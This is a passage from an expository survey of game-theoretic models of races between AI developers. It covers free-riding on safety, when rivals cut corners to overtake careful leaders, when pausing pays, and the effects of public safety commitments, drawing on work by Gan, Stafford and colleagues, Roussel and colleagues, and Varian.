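| Payoff to each if both wait | 0.092 | 0.171 |
| Payoff for releasing early while the rival waits | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Payoff for waiting while the rival releases early | 0.16 | 0.02 |
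| What happens | Both wait | Both release early |

Choi and colleagues call the first case insufficient entry and the second a race to the bottom. In the first, each developer does better by waiting, whatever the rival does, although both would earn slightly more if both released early. In the second, each does better by releasing early, whatever the rival does, although both would earn much more if both waited.

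If tests are perfect, nobody needs to learn from a rival's release, so only the race to the bottom can occur. With both periods weighted equally, the gain from going early is the chance that both systems are safe, multiplied by the early developer's market share above one half. If an early release has an expected first-period loss and the gain is larger than that loss, both developers release early. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole of it, both may release early or both may wait, depending on what each expects of the other. A race in this range comes from fear of missing out, and it can happen because developers that release together split the first-period loss. Seeing a rival wait therefore makes waiting more attractive.

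When tests are imperfect and the systems have the same faults, the developers may release too late instead. With the market share and test in the table's first column, if the chance of an unsafe system is between about 57% and 61%, neither developer releases early and both are worse off as a result. The range is narrow, and the table shows that the loss is small.

Choi and colleagues also look at partly similar systems, with the same costs and weights as in the table. As the danger rises, insufficient entry replaces the race to the bottom, and above a danger of about 73% no developer releases early, whether they compete or cooperate. At a danger of 60%, the switch between these two problems happens when the early developer keeps 75% of the market, excluding races that depend on fear of missing out. More similar systems generally make both problems more likely.

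"Insufficient" here means too little to maximize the developers' joint profit. Choi and colleagues find that the public is best off if both developers wait, provided that a failure would do enough harm to society and the two periods count equally. In that case, free-riding helps the public by delaying a release, whereas in Hoel's model it harms the public. A developer that holds back a release may also look careful when it is only waiting for its rival to take the risk. Choi and colleagues' model leaves out investment in safety, so it doesn't show whether the waiting developer would spend less on precautions.

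### The pressure to race, divided into parts

Gan measures the pressure to race by how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. He measures danger by adding up the hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe, over the whole period of development. If three developers followed a common rule that served them jointly, they would accept a month's delay if it reduced this total by at least 0.25 percentage points. When they race, they require a reduction of about 8.3 points.

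That figure has three parts. Discounting, the preference for earlier profits, accounts for 0.25 points. The hazard externality adds 0.50 points, because each developer's system produces only a third of the shared hazard. A developer that waits a month alone removes a third of the hazard that a joint delay would remove but still loses a full month, so it demands three times as much. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest, since a developer that waits is less likely to win the commercial prize.

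These sizes depend on a scenario in which three developers each put half of their computing power into capability research and 5% into safety. They take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an illustrative example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would put exactly half of their computing power into research. At that strength, a one-year lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

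The contest part is therefore whatever remains after subtracting the other two, so it would include any other reason for racing. It also depends heavily on the assumed chance of catastrophe. At 25%, the total falls to about 1.7 points and the contest part to about 1. Below about 12%, discounting and the externality are enough to explain the race, so developers who believed the risk was that low would race this hard even if they didn't care who won. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10%, although he argues that the risk at full speed should be higher than these general estimates.

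The hazard externality is a shortfall in caution like the one that kept both developers at 1/3 in the additive example, not a response to a rival's caution. In Gan's model, a safer rival makes a developer more likely to survive, which raises the value of its own caution and the value of going faster in the same proportion. These effects cancel out, so only the contest gives the developer a reason to react. This differs from the earlier product example, where precautions cost the same whether or not there was a disaster.

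Gan finds that rivals react only moderately to restraint. If one of the three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of their computing power. Each of those two then has a nearly even chance of winning the prize, and by Gan's formula another month's lead is worth about a tenth less to it than before. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three followed the same rule. But when the prize is smaller relative to what a developer keeps without it, slight restraint by one developer makes the others speed up.

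Something closer to free-riding appears when safety research becomes more productive for everyone, as it might if one developer published a better method. If it became 25% more productive and the developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. Going faster cancels about a quarter of the benefit. The developers don't cut any precautions, because Gan holds the share of computing power spent on safety fixed.

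### Telling free-riding from exploitation in data

Trade economists have studied a similar problem. When one country cuts its emissions, another may pollute more because the air is already cleaner or because dirty industries have moved there. *Free trade and global warming* (Copeland and Taylor, 2005) divides a country's response to emissions elsewhere into a free-riding effect, a competitive effect that works through trade (carbon leakage) and an income effect.

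Gan's split suggests a way to tell free-riders from exploiters among AI developers. Their responses to particular events would reveal more than their overall speed or safety spending, because different mixtures of motives can produce the same overall figure. If a university or a government institute publishes a useful safety method, a free-rider has a reason to cut its own work on the same problem, but an exploiter has no new reason to cut anything, since the publisher isn't in the race.

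In the opposite case, a rival delays a release or tightens its containment, which slows it down but gives others no safety work they can use. A developer that cuts its precautions in response is probably trying to overtake the rival, particularly if it cuts them only when the rival is within reach. A free-rider should care much less about the size of the capability gap.

A third explanation could make the first test misleading. A developer may cut its precautions because the published work convinced it that the danger was smaller than it had thought, much as Brandt's countries learn about costs. One way to check is to see whether other organisations that already had the method also cut their precautions. Good news about the danger should lead them to relax, but free-riding would give them no new reason to do so.

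### Does the fear of destruction prevent free-riding?

One might object that developers who expect to die in the disaster have a strong reason to prevent it and would be foolish to leave the safety work to a rival.

The additive example allows for this, since the disaster could be the developer's own destruction. If survival is worth 10 to each developer instead of 1, both choose a safety level of about 0.48 and the chance of disaster falls from 5.6% to about 0.1%. But when one developer sees its rival take extra care, it now cuts its own care by 91% of that increase, compared with 50% before. Both want a total safety level close to 1, so each supplies whatever the other leaves out. The objection is therefore right that frightened developers take more care, but they still free-ride. In the earlier product example, higher stakes would strengthen matching instead.

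Fear of destruction doesn't remove the shortfall either. In Gan's model, a catastrophe wipes out the stakes of all three developers, including the one that caused it. Each developer counts its own loss but ignores the equal losses of the other two, so it gives the danger a third of the weight that the three would give it together. Even together, the three would ignore the losses of everyone else.

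The objection works better against the kind of free-riding that Choi and colleagues describe. In their model, a failed release harms society and the responsible developer, but the rival survives and can learn from the failure. If the failure would also destroy the rival, the rival can't learn anything by waiting.

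## When does a rival cut corners to overtake a careful developer?

In the 2013 game, a follower gains by overtaking the leader whenever the leader's safety level is higher than the capability gap divided by enmity. Beyond that point, every further precaution the leader visibly takes makes overtaking more attractive. How far this applies to other races depends mainly on whether a tiny advantage is enough to win.

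### The overtaking threshold

Call the leader's safety level s and the capability gap D. As in the earlier example, a follower that overtakes does best with a safety level just under s − D, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − D. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if

s − D > (1 − e)s, or s > D/e

Suppose the gap is 0.1 and enmity is 0.5, which makes the threshold 0.2. If the leader's safety level is 0.6, the follower expects a payoff of about 0.5 from overtaking and 0.3 from losing. Overtaking raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 50% and lowers the leader's expected payoff from 0.6 to 0.25. If the leader had stayed at 0.2, the follower would have expected 0.1 whether it overtook or lost.

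The follower's gain from overtaking is es − D. In the example, this is 0 when the leader's safety level is 0.2, rises to 0.2 when the level is 0.6, and reaches 0.4 when the leader takes full precautions. The gain grows because each extra point of the leader's safety adds a full point to the follower's payoff from overtaking but only half a point to its payoff from losing.

To aim just below s − D, the follower has to know s. Suppose it can't see the leader's safety level and thinks 0.3 and 0.6 are equally likely. Its best choice is just under 0.5, which wins only if the leader is at 0.6. Dropping to just under 0.2 would guarantee a win, but one too dangerous to be worth much. The chance of disaster, averaged over the two cases, is 60%. If the follower can see the leader's level, it overtakes in both cases, dropping only as far as it needs to, and the average rises to 65%.

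### Close races and bitter rivals

The table shows the highest safety level that a leader can choose before overtaking becomes worthwhile.

| Capability gap | Enmity 0.2 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

To overtake the leader, the follower has to be less safe than the leader by at least the size of the gap, so in a close race a small difference in safety is enough. Enmity determines how much the follower gains by overtaking, since a follower that barely minds losing has little to gain from winning. If the gap is at least as large as enmity, the leader can take full precautions without giving the follower a reason to overtake. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* likewise mentions that developers who learn they are far behind may give up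 the prize, which lowers the risk.

Adding developers usually makes the race closer. When capabilities are random, as in the 2013 game, the average gap between the top two is a third of the maximum capability with two developers and a sixth with five. This is why Armstrong and colleagues find that extra developers always increase the danger when everyone's capability is public. If skill hardly matters, so that all developers are about equally capable, nobody takes any precautions in the only equilibrium.

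A leader whose safety level is above the threshold may still do better by letting the follower overtake it than by lowering its safety level to 0.2. That choice belongs under the topic of public commitment.

### When a lead only improves the odds

In the example, under the winner-takes-all rule, a follower facing a leader at 0.6 can go from certain defeat to certain victory by lowering its safety level from 0.51 to 0.49. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post written partly with Nuño Sempere, describes this jump as a cliff in the payoffs. Because a tiny increase in danger greatly improves the follower's result, cutting safety is worthwhile even for a developer that would much prefer a rival's safe victory to a disaster.

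The post then replaces the cliff with a smooth contest, in which a small cut in safety buys only a small increase in the chance of winning. A developer should then cut safety only if

(percentage fall in its chance of being safe) / (percentage rise in its chance of winning) < 1 − (1 − e)s₂/s₁

where s₁ is its own safety level and s₂ its rival's. The right-hand side is the share of its expected payoff that it would lose if the rival won instead.

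Suppose both developers have a safety level of 0.8, each has an even chance of winning, and enmity is 0.5. The right-hand side is then 0.5, so a 1% cut in safety is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of winning by more than 2%, from 50% to above 51%. Against a careless rival at 0.4, a rise of about 1.3% would be enough. A rival's caution therefore makes a developer less willing to cut corners, provided that this caution doesn't also change how much speed the developer gains from a cut.

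With an enmity of 0.5, a developer at a safety level of 0.4 would rather lose to a rival at 0.9, because losing gives it a payoff of 0.45 and winning gives it 0.4. The post says a developer would rather lose to any safer rival, but that holds only when enmity is 0. With an enmity of 0.5, the rival has to be more than twice as safe.

An invented example shows how much the winning rule matters. Keep the gap at 0.1 and enmity at 0.5, but let the follower win with probability

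p = 1/(1 + exp(−x/σ))

where x is the follower's score minus the leader's and σ measures how much luck matters. When σ is close to 0, the higher score wins almost every time. When σ is 0.2, cutting safety from 0.51 to 0.49 against a leader at 0.6 raises the follower's chance only from 49% to 51%. The table compares the follower's best responses under the two rules.

| Leader's safety level | Follower's response if the higher score always wins | Chance of disaster | Follower's response if σ is 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
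|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Lets the leader win | 80% | 0.36 | 77% |
| 0.25 | Just under 0.15 | 85% | 0.39 | 72% |
| 0.60 | Just under 0.50 | 50% | 0.61 | 40% |

Under winner-takes-all, the leader crosses the threshold when it raises its safety level from 0.20 to 0.25, so the follower overtakes and the risk rises by 5 percentage points. In the smooth contest, which has no threshold, the follower responds to the same change by taking slightly more care, and the risk falls by 5 points. For each point of safety that the leader adds, the follower adds 1 − e(1 − p) points, which is always positive in this example. Caution still lowers the leader's chance of winning, because the follower matches only part of it. As the leader goes from 0.20 to 0.60, the follower's chance of winning rises from 22% to 36%.

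Luck makes the most difference when the developers are equally capable. With the same enmity, both take no precautions if the higher score always wins, but both choose a safety level of 0.8 if σ is 0.2. Luck has to matter a good deal to prevent corner-cutting, however. If σ is 0.05, a follower facing a leader at 0.6 drops to 0.46, wins 69% of the time and brings the chance of disaster to about 50%. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more decisive.

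Readers of the forum post disagreed about which picture is more realistic. One argued that real races mostly lack cliffs, since nobody is sure who will win and a developer that comes second can still capture a lot of value. Another replied that the main pressure comes from gradual rewards, because a company gets money and influence in proportion to its capabilities at every stage and can't pay for a large research team without showing something profitable. The second reader is right that a smooth contest still rewards speed. Unlike a cliff, though, a smooth contest gives a developer no special reason to speed up when it sees a rival being careful.

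In another case from the discussion, a developer cuts corners without any enmity. Suppose it has a 10% chance of winning and its AI would be safe 80% of the time, while a reckless rival's would be safe only 20% of the time. The overall chance of a safe result is 26%. If the developer fully copied the rival's priorities, it would win half the time, but its AI would be just as unsafe, and the chance of a safe result would fall to 20%. It does best by moving three-eighths of the way toward the rival's priorities, which raises its chance of winning to 25% and the chance of a safe result to 29%. A reader worked out the rule behind this after finding a mistake in the post, and the author agreed. This developer is trying to keep a dangerous rival from winning, so it would have no reason to cut corners if it saw the rival taking as much care as it does.

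### Which followers deploy unsafely?

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models two rival states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and can see the other's. In every period, both choose at the same time whether to deploy and how powerful a version to use. A version at the limit of a state's knowledge is the most likely to win, but also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both. A version one level below the limit is weaker and safer. A state that waits may move up a level, and at level 3 there is no risk. The winner gets 0, the loser gets −e, and each gets −1 in a disaster.

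A simplified calculation shows what tempts the follower. Suppose it is at level 1, the leader is at level 2, and the follower is sure to lose unless it deploys now. Let h be the chance that its deployment settles the race, either by winning or by causing a disaster, and let d be the chance of disaster. Deploying gains the follower e if it wins and costs it 1 − e if there is a disaster. It therefore pays if e(h − d) > (1 − e)d, which simplifies to

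eh > d

If h is 30% and d is 11%, the follower deploys when enmity is above about 0.37. It waits at any level of enmity if its technology is too weak to give it much chance of winning.

Now suppose the follower catches up. At level 2 it can deploy a version that is just as likely to settle the race but has only a 1% chance of causing a disaster. If it waits, it expects to lose only half the time, so it deploys if eh/2 > d, which requires an enmity of just 0.07. Tied developers are therefore more willing to deploy than a follower, but each of their deployments is much less dangerous.

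In the full model, the result depends on the product of enmity and the effectiveness of the weaker technology. When the product is very low, everyone waits for level 3 and there is no disaster. In the middle range, tied developers deploy but a follower does not, so the risk rises if the follower catches up. When the product is high, the follower deploys its most dangerous version, so the risk falls if it catches up. Stafford and colleagues prove this for a limited range of risks and rates of progress, and their numerical calculations suggest that it holds more widely. They also assume that developers settle on the safest available equilibrium, so these are best-case results.

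This seems to contradict the 2013 game, in which the closest races are always the most dangerous. In that game, equally capable developers cut safety to zero because the slightest advantage wins. In this model, tied developers have an even chance of winning with the same version, and a less powerful version can still win. A follower that still has a chance has to rely on technology it doesn't understand well. A hostile follower of this kind may also make the leader less careful, since the leader's winning first would prevent the follower from causing a disaster.

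Making the trade-off between safety and performance less severe can raise the overall chance of disaster. In one example from Stafford and colleagues, enmity is 0.3 and a version one level below the limit has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If a version at the limit has a 22% chance, neither developer deploys while one is ahead, and both use the safer version if they draw level. By the paper's formulas, the overall chance of disaster is then about 4%. If safety research reduces the 22% to 16%, both developers always deploy at the limit, and the overall chance rises to about 17%. Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, the same kind of adjustment drivers make when they go faster because they have better brakes.

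A large enough improvement reduces the overall risk. A small one also reduces it if hostile developers are already deploying their most powerful versions, because they have no further risks to take. Raising enmity never makes the race safer. Stafford and colleagues note that outsiders could, in theory, reduce the danger from a hostile follower by helping it catch up or by helping the leader pull away, but they think reducing enmity may work better.

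The developers in the model see each other's knowledge but choose their versions of the technology at the same time, so the model doesn't directly show how a follower would respond to visible caution. It does suggest that the followers to worry about are those that hate losing, have technology good enough to win, and would have to deploy it before they understood it.

### When is pausing in a developer's own interest?

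In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Each state can only race or pause. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1. One that races has a safety level of 0.85, so it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins.

The chance of winning follows the same curve as in the smooth contest above. If σ and the capability gap are both 0.1, the leader wins 73% of the time when both states make the same choice. A state that races while its rival pauses adds 0.15 to its relative score, which multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. Racing alone would raise the leader's chance from 73% to 92%, or the follower's from 27% to 62%.

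The winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage and plays the same role as enmity. Both states get −C in a catastrophe. In the 2013 game, a catastrophe is never worse than losing to the most hated rival, but here it can be many times worse.

The table applies Roussel and colleagues' formulas to three capability gaps, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1.

| Capability gap | Low cost of catastrophe | Middle range | High cost of catastrophe |
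|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Both race (C below 1.6) | Both race or both pause (1.6 to 8.9) | Both pause (above 8.9) |
| 0.1 | Both race (C below 2.8) | Both race or both pause (2.8 to 4.3) | Both pause (above 4.3) |
| 0.3 | The leader pauses and the follower races (C below 3.9) | None | Both pause (above 3.9) |

In the middle range, each state wants to pause if the other pauses and race if the other races. Roussel and colleagues call this the world of trust. A follower that sees the leader pause will also pause. With a gap of 0.1 and C at 2, the same follower would race when the leader pauses. Whether the follower matches the leader's visible caution or exploits it depends on how much worse it thinks a catastrophe would be than losing.

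With a gap of 0.3, the leader pauses because it is so likely to win anyway. If C is below 3.9, the follower takes advantage of the pause, which raises its chance of winning from 5% to 18% and creates a roughly 3% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues call this subversion.

When the leader pauses, the follower pauses too only if the harm from a catastrophe is large enough. This threshold rises with the gap between them, from 1.6 to 2.8 to 3.9, and levels off at about 4.2. In the 2013 game, by contrast, a large gap leads the follower to give up. Here a distant follower has little chance of winning and so little chance of causing a catastrophe. Racing makes it several times more likely to win, and it risks causing a catastrophe only if it wins, so it may race however far behind it is.

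A smaller prize makes pausing easier. With a gap of 0.1, reducing W from 1 to 0.7 lowers the follower's threshold from 2.8 to about 1.7. Raising σ to 0.2, which makes luck more important, lowers it from 2.8 to 1.2. But if racing carries a 5% risk instead of 15%, the threshold rises to about 4.8, even though racing then gives less of a boost. The 15% figure is Roussel and colleagues' estimate from surveys of AI researchers, who disagree widely, so the exact boundaries aren't reliable.

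A bigger limitation is that pausing in the model means developing more slowly with full precautions. The two states' chances of winning always add up to 100%, even when both pause, so one of them still builds superintelligence, and does so safely. The model therefore supports the case for two states being careful together, but it is much weaker evidence about whether either would accept a moratorium that postponed superintelligence indefinitely.

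### Does racing always dominate?

Roussel and colleagues argue that a state does better by racing, whatever its rival does, only if the harm from losing control of superintelligence would be smaller than what the state hopes to gain by winning. They are replying to opponents of a moratorium, who often argue that racing is better in every case. They quote the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which warned that a moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

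Under their formulas, with a gap of 0.1, racing is the leader's best choice whatever the follower does only if C is below about 0.4. For the follower, the limit is 2.8. If C is 2 for both states, meaning that each regards a catastrophe as twice as bad as winning is good, the leader would pause if the follower did, but the follower would race anyway, so the leader races too. The claim that racing always dominates is therefore wrong about the leader in this case.

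In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find a similar split between two cases for firms that develop a technology over time. When the risk is low compared with the profit from going further, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too. They cite Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These statements fit the second case better than the first, though a chief executive loses nothing by making them.

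The game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also has three zones when developers must choose between always being safe and always being unsafe. If the maximum risk from unsafe development is below about 52%, the only equilibrium is for both developers to be unsafe. Between 52% and 92%, both being safe and both being unsafe are equilibria. Above 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to be safe. These thresholds are much higher because of that game's payoffs, which include a large prize for winning. The people who played the game took more risks when they fell behind.

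In *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on their paper, Roussel and colleagues accept that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect to gain more than they lose by racing. They think growing concern about losing control of AI is moving states towards the conditions for a pause. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes, which show that more people are worried, but not that any state now considers a catastrophe harmful enough to make it stop racing.

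## What happens when one developer commits to safety publicly and first?

A developer that publicly binds itself to a safety level before its rival chooses can influence the rival's choice. The first developer gains by committing to less safety than it would if both chose at the same time when the rival would free-ride on extra safety, and to more when the rival would match it. In a close winner-takes-all race between two developers, the developer that is ahead may do best by committing to full safety and letting the other win.

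The table shows three invented examples that reuse payoffs from the earlier sections. In each, the first mover chooses a safety level that it can't revise, and the second mover sees that level exactly before choosing its own. Each cell gives the result of simultaneous play, followed by the result when one developer commits first. In the winner-takes-all race, the capability gap is 0.1, the enmity is 0.5, and the leader moves first.

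| | Additive | Product | Winner takes all |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mover's safety level | 0.333, then 0.2 | 0.214, then 0.293 | 0.2, then 1 |
| Second mover's safety level | 0.333, then 0.4 | 0.214, then 0.238 | 0.1, then just under 0.9 |
| Chance of avoiding disaster | 94.4%, then 92% | 51%, then 58.5% | 20%, then almost 90% |
| First mover's payoff | 0.889, then 0.9 | 0.130, then 0.133 | 0.2, then about 0.45 |
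| Second mover's payoff | 0.889, then 0.84 | 0.130, then 0.147 | 0.1, then about 0.9 |

### When the rival would free-ride

In the additive example, the second mover's best response to a safety level of s₁ is (1 − s₁)/2, so it reduces its own safety by half of whatever the first mover adds. The first mover therefore gets half the usual benefit from each unit of safety but still pays the full cost. It chooses 0.2, the level at which its marginal benefit, (1 − S)/2, equals its marginal cost, s₁, where S is total safety. The second mover chooses 0.4. Total safety falls from 0.667 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster rises from 5.6% to 8%.

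The first mover uses its commitment to shift safety work onto its rival. This wouldn't work if both developers chose at the same time, because if the rival expected the first developer to choose a safety level of 0.2 and responded with 0.4, the first developer would want to choose 0.3 instead. Each developer would like to move first.

This is an instance of a general result. *Sequential Contributions to Public-Goods* (Varian, 1994) shows that people supply less of a public good when they contribute in sequence than when they contribute simultaneously. The proof for two contributors in an earlier draft, *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (Varian, 1990), assumes that people want more of both the public good and their own consumption as they become richer. The first mover does at least as well as it would if both contributed simultaneously, because it can choose the same contribution and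 get the same result.

Suppose the first mover commits to contributing more than it would in simultaneous play. The second mover then contributes less. If the first mover were still at least as well off as in simultaneous play, it would be even better off if the second mover didn't cut back. The larger amount would then have been the better choice in simultaneous play too, which contradicts the smaller amount being its best choice there. The first mover therefore never commits to more than its simultaneous contribution. Since the second mover makes up only part of any reduction, the total can't rise.

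The total amount of safety can depend heavily on which developer commits first. In one of Varian's examples, each unit of the public good costs the same and one contributor values it more than the other. Suppose a worried developer would supply 1 unit of safety if it were alone, and a less worried one would supply 0.6. If they move simultaneously, the worried developer supplies 1 and the other nothing. If the worried developer can commit first, it commits to supplying nothing, and the other has to supply 0.6. The worried developer would supply safety itself only if the other would supply less than about 0.37. If the less worried developer commits first, it also commits to nothing, and the worried one still supplies 1.

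Under Varian's formulas, the less worried developer would pay up to 0.91 to move first, and the more worried one up to 0.49. The less worried developer would therefore win an auction for the first move, which is the safer order.

Varian also describes a first move that raises total contributions. Each contributor gains by offering to pay part of the other's costs, because a small subsidy can persuade the other to contribute most of the public good. If both choose their subsidies before either contributes, they provide the amount that is best for them jointly. When they value the public good equally, each pays half of the other's costs. A developer that expects free-riding might therefore achieve more by offering its rival computing power for shared safety research than by publicly promising to do more of the research itself.

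Varian's prediction that sequential play lowers total contributions is weaker when the first mover doesn't know how much the second cares. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) finds that early contributors then hesitate to rely on later ones, and the expected total may be higher in sequential play. In the laboratory, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009) finds lower totals in sequential play. But Nosenzo and Sefton (2010) find that when people can choose when to move, they tend to avoid the order that lowers the total.

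### When the rival would match

In the product example, the second mover adds 0.3 points of safety for every point the first mover adds. The first mover takes this into account and commits to 0.293 instead of 0.214. The second mover then chooses 0.238, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 51% to 58.5%. About three-quarters of the improvement comes from the first mover's precautions and the rest from the second mover's response.

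Both developers gain, but the second gains more because it takes fewer precautions. Each would therefore prefer the other to go first, and both may wait. If the first mover commits to a safety level above about 0.37, it does worse than in simultaneous play. At the maximum of 0.5, the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 80%, but the first mover's payoff is 0.115, compared with 0.130 in simultaneous play.

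The direction also reverses here in the earlier variation, where caution hurts a developer more when its rival is careful. The first mover then commits to a safety level of 0.122 instead of 0.136, and the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 40.5% to 39.7%.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and find that commitment devices can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three teach, explains that when a firm convincingly commits to slower, safer development, its competitors slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Caution also leads to more caution in the product example.

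Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar benefit when a cautious public developer enters the race. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety ahead of speed would encourage private firms to be more cautious. Committing to safety might be easier for such a project than for a company, since the project doesn't need to win to survive. Ordinary newcomers make this race more dangerous, so the benefit depends on the public developer actually being cautious.

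Gan's model is less encouraging. If one of the three labs commits to cutting capability research from 50% to 10% of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only to 46%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 68%. A rule holding all three to 10% would reduce it to 52%. Whether the lab limits itself to 10%, 5% or almost 0%, its commitment achieves 27% to 30% of the reduction in risk that the same limit would bring if it bound all three.

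Whether rivals slow down at all in response to a small commitment depends on the number of developers and the size of the prize. Let N be the number of developers, Π the prize and B what a developer keeps if it survives without the prize. Rivals slow down if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the ratio is smaller. With two developers, the right-hand side is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three, the prize has to be worth more than three times what a developer keeps without it, and with four, more than eight times. Gan's main scenario has three developers and a ratio of exactly 3, so a small commitment by one has no effect on the other two. The condition applies when the developers start out level, and it says nothing about one that is already far ahead.

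### Letting the rival win

In the winner-takes-all example, the leader can keep its lead only with a safety level of 0.2 or less, which leaves at least an 80% chance of disaster. If it commits to full safety, the follower overtakes it with a safety level just under 0.9. The leader loses, but its expected payoff is about 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, more than twice what it would expect from winning.

The follower can see that the leader is at 1 and knows the leader will stay there, so it has no reason to drop below 0.9. If the leader can revise its choice, its announcement achieves nothing, because the step-by-step undercutting described earlier will bring it back to 0.2.

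A hostile leader won't make this commitment. At an enmity of 0.9, it can stay in front with a safety level of 0.111. If it commits to full safety and loses, it expects only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so it prefers to win with an 89% chance of disaster rather than let a rival win with a 10% chance. In general, writing D for the gap and e for enmity, letting the follower win is better for the leader if

(1 − e)(1 − D) > D/e

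With a gap of 0.1, this condition holds for enmities between about 0.13 and 0.87. Below that range, a follower that dislikes losing as little as the leader does lets the leader win with a high level of safety. If the gap is 0.2 or more, the condition never holds, because the leader can already take enough care and still win.

The follower could commit instead, as in an earlier example. Committing to a safety level of 0.9 lets the leader win at full safety, which raises the leader's payoff to 1 and the follower's to 0.5. The follower gains from this at any enmity below 1, because if it is going to lose anyway, it prefers that the leader win safely. But each developer does better when the other commits (1 instead of 0.45 for the leader, 0.9 instead of 0.5 for the follower), so each has a reason to hold out for the other to give up the race.

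The leader gives up less by committing if luck affects who wins. This example keeps the gap at 0.1 and enmity at 0.5, but uses the smooth contest from the previous section with σ at 0.2. In simultaneous play, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.84 and the follower 0.78, which gives an 81% chance of avoiding disaster. If the leader commits to full safety, the follower raises its level to 0.90, each wins half the time, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 95%. The leader's payoff increases from 0.64 to about 0.73.

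Polborn claims in a footnote that if developers moved one after another, only the safest equilibrium of the simultaneous game would remain. He doesn't prove this there or in the appendix, but part of the argument is easy to supply for two identical developers. The second mover exactly matches any risk above the floor, so in that range the first mover sets the risk for both. The first mover prefers less risk, which rules out the needlessly reckless equilibria.

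But the first mover can also go below the floor, and in Polborn's numerical example it should. With a prize of 0.1 and a responsiveness of 3, both developers run a 6.7% risk in the safest equilibrium, and each has an expected payoff of −0.02. Surviving without the prize is worth 0, so each would be better off giving up the prize if that removed the risk. If the first mover limits its system to a 0.1% risk, the second can win almost every time with a risk of about 0.4% and has no reason to go higher. The first mover's payoff rises to about −0.0025. Staying at the floor is better than giving up completely only if the responsiveness is below about 2.1. The footnote's claim therefore seems too pessimistic for very competitive races between two developers.

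A third developer can undo all of this. Suppose the leader is 0.1 ahead of the second developer, which is 0.05 ahead of a third, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader commits to full safety, the other two still race each other. When they choose simultaneously, the second developer can stay ahead of the third only with a safety level of 0.1 or less. The chance of avoiding disaster falls from 20% to 10%, and the leader's payoff falls from 0.2 to 0.05. In Polborn's example, too, if one of three developers withdrew from the race, the other two would run a 6.7% risk instead of the 6.1% that all three would have run.

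UChicago Harris reports a related explanation from Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote the AGI model, for why firms may race even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so the firm may as well try to win. Withdrawing helps only if the remaining firms become more careful. Fudenberg and Koh include this possibility in their two-firm model, where a firm that pauses alone can still benefit because its rival also wants to avoid disaster.

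### When the first mover knows more about the danger

So far, both developers have known how dangerous the technology is. If only one of them knows, its precautions may also persuade the other that the danger is real. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, asked how a leader can get rational people to follow her voluntarily when she has an incentive to mislead them. In the model, as *Leading the Ignorant* describes it, the head of a team knows how productive its work will be and always benefits when the others work harder. When the return is high, she works harder herself where they can see it, which Hermalin calls leading by example.

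A hypothetical example shows why a developer can't convince its rival of a danger just by announcing it. The danger is equally likely to be serious or mild, and only the first developer knows which. Each unit of safety, whoever provides it, is worth 0.6 to each developer if the danger is serious and 0.3 if it is mild. Each developer loses half the square of its own safety level. It would choose 0.6 if it knew the danger was serious, 0.3 if it knew it was mild, and 0.45 if it couldn't tell. The informed developer gains from its rival's precautions either way, so it would always warn of serious danger, and the rival therefore has no reason to believe the warning.

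Suppose the informed developer must act first and in public. If the danger is mild, convincing the rival that it is serious would raise the rival's safety level from 0.3 to 0.6, which is worth 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 to the informed developer. The rival will therefore believe the danger is serious only if the first developer's safety level is too high to be worth faking for that gain, which means at least 0.72. When the danger is serious, the first developer chooses 0.72 and its rival 0.6, for a total of 1.32, compared with 1.05 if the rival had learned nothing. When the danger is mild, both choose 0.3, for a total of 0.6, compared with 0.75 if the rival had learned nothing.

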